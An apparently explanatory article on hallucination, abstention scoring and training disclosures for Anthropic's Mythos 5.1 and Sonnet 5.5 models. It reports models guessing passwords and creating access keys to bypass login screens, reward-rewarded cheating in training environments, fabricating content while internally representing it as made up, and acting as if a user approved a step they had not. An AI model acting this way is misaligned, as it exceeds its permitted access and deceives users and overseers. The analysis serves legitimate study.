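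Anthropic reports improvements in other releases too. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, it describes hallucination in general as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. On its Transparency Hub, a website that summarises its system cards, Anthropic (2026) reports that Sonnet 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5 on seven of eight misleading behaviours in the audit, all except evasiveness about sensitive topics. If these are the same eight behaviours as in the September card, input hallucination was among those that improved. The results suggest steady progress across the family, but they don't show how today's models would do on the missing-attachment cases from April.

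### Fewer invented inputs, less abstention

Although Mythos 5.1 hallucinated fewer inputs, it abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions. Anthropic tested it on the public part of AA-Omniscience, a set of questions on 41 topics that models must answer from memory. The score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, slightly below Mythos 5 but within the margin of error. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones than Mythos 5.

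According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, the model declined 2% of the questions. Since the correct, wrong and declined shares must add up to 100%, it answered about 77.5% correctly and 20.5% wrongly. Of the questions it didn't answer correctly, it declined only about one in eleven.

This scoring favours abstention more than the right-or-wrong grading that Kalai and colleagues criticise, but a model still gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer instead of 1, Mythos 5.1's score would fall from 0.57 to 0.16. Two models with nearly equal scores can therefore give wrong answers at quite different rates, which matters to a user whom a wrong answer would harm. For example, *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article on the earlier Claude Fable 5, reports that the model came first on the combined AA-Omniscience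 index but only fifteenth on a measure of how often a model avoids a wrong answer by admitting ignorance.

Sonnet 5.5 changed in the same direction as Mythos 5.1. It gave more right answers than Sonnet 5 and slightly more wrong ones, so it must have declined fewer questions.

In the research model from *Abstain-R1*, abstention spread from mathematics to questions about the world. Mythos 5.1, by contrast, invented missing inputs less often but also abstained less often on factual questions. A simple explanation is that detecting a missing contract only requires a model to check its prompt, whereas detecting that it hasn't learned a date requires it to assess its own memory. Training could improve the first ability without affecting the second, and a single "hallucination rate" covering both would hide the difference.

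### A login screen without a password

The September card also describes a case where training rewarded a model for guessing a missing input. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to train its models on tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen. Early in the training of Mythos 5.1, the company found that a small fraction of these tasks opened with a login screen, but the prompt gave no suitable username or password. Training favoured attempts where the model guessed common credentials, such as "admin" and "admin123". In extreme cases, the model created new access keys to get past the login.

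As in Olivia's incomplete contest, the model lacks information it needs, and here it has nobody to ask. If the reward depends only on finishing the task, it favours guessing, just as right-or-wrong scoring does. The card describes the incentive but doesn't give the reward. A wrong guess here is also worse than a wrong number, because the model is trying to enter an account without permission.

Anthropic then built a test from computer tasks where this fault had not appeared in training. Every Claude model in production tried to guess or find login details in 100% of the runs. Mythos 5.1 also tried more serious ways around the restrictions in about 20% of its runs.

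These results contrast with the April test, in which Mythos Preview usually acknowledged that it lacked a tool. The models and settings differ, but the comparison suggests that a model that reports missing inputs in a single reply may not do so as an agent with a task to finish. Saying that something is missing is a natural reply to a user's question, but an agent that says so at a login screen has to give up on its task.

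Earlier models also guessed passwords in every run, so Mythos 5.1's habit can't come only from tasks that were new in its training run. Earlier training may have contained similar tasks, since Anthropic says it had not rechecked its older environments after improving its checks. General persistence, learned from many tasks where trying again helps, could also produce this behaviour.

The case also shows how an average can hide a failure. An automated classifier flagged misuse of login details in 0.43% of episodes across Mythos 5.1's training, but the model tried to get past the login screen in every task that had one. The overall rate was low presumably because most episodes had no login screen.

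Anthropic responded by auditing all of its computer-use environments. About half rewarded some kind of cheating or made it possible, and the company temporarily removed these from future training. It also added environments designed to discourage cheating.

A model may sometimes make something up even when it internally represents the material as fabricated. For the September card, Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal values into plain-language descriptions. It applied the tool mainly to sessions from an early version of Mythos 5.1 that its monitoring had flagged as concerning. In some sessions, the model made something up while the descriptions indicated that it represented the material as fabricated. In others, it acted as if the user had approved a step when the user hadn't.

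This fits Xiros and colleagues' finding that a model's internal values can carry information about a gap that its response ignores. But a model generates the tool's descriptions, so they may be wrong, and sessions selected for being concerning can't show how common the behaviour is. If it is common, teaching models to detect missing inputs will help less than rewarding them for acting on what they detect.

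### What the companies disclose about training

In the April card, Anthropic calls reducing hallucinations and improving honesty "a core training objective for Claude", but its general descriptions of how it pursues that objective are much vaguer. For Fable 5.1, it lists internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models as training data, then mentions "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" meant to make the model's behaviour match the constitution. The Transparency Hub uses almost the same sentence for Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and Mowshowitz (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026) found no meaningful change in the card's training summary.

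These summaries omit nearly everything that mattered in the published experiments. They don't state whether training included prompts with missing attachments, or what share of the mixture those prompts made up, although that share had a large effect on the small research models. They also omit whether clarifying questions were rewarded more than abstentions, and how large the penalty was for requesting a file the model already had. Without these details, other developers can't copy what worked for Claude.

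The published scores don't show why Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.6 on missing inputs. The two models may differ in size, initial training data, fine-tuning examples and rewards, and any of these could have helped. So could a general improvement in reading long prompts carefully. Anthropic similarly warns that differences between models in its measures of cheating during training may reflect the different mix of environments it used to train each one.

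The company saves copies of its models throughout training, and the September card plots how often Mythos 5.1 mentioned a grader in each sixth of its reinforcement learning. Running the thousand prompts from April on the same copies would show when invented inputs became less common, much as the Tülu 3 releases showed when abstention fell. A sharp change during reinforcement learning would at least rule out the initial training as the main cause.

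Timing alone wouldn't identify the responsible examples, because a single stage mixes many kinds of task. To identify them, Anthropic would have to train two copies of a model that differ only in whether they are trained on prompts with missing inputs, then test both on incomplete and complete prompts. This would be expensive for a model the size of Mythos but much cheaper for a small one.
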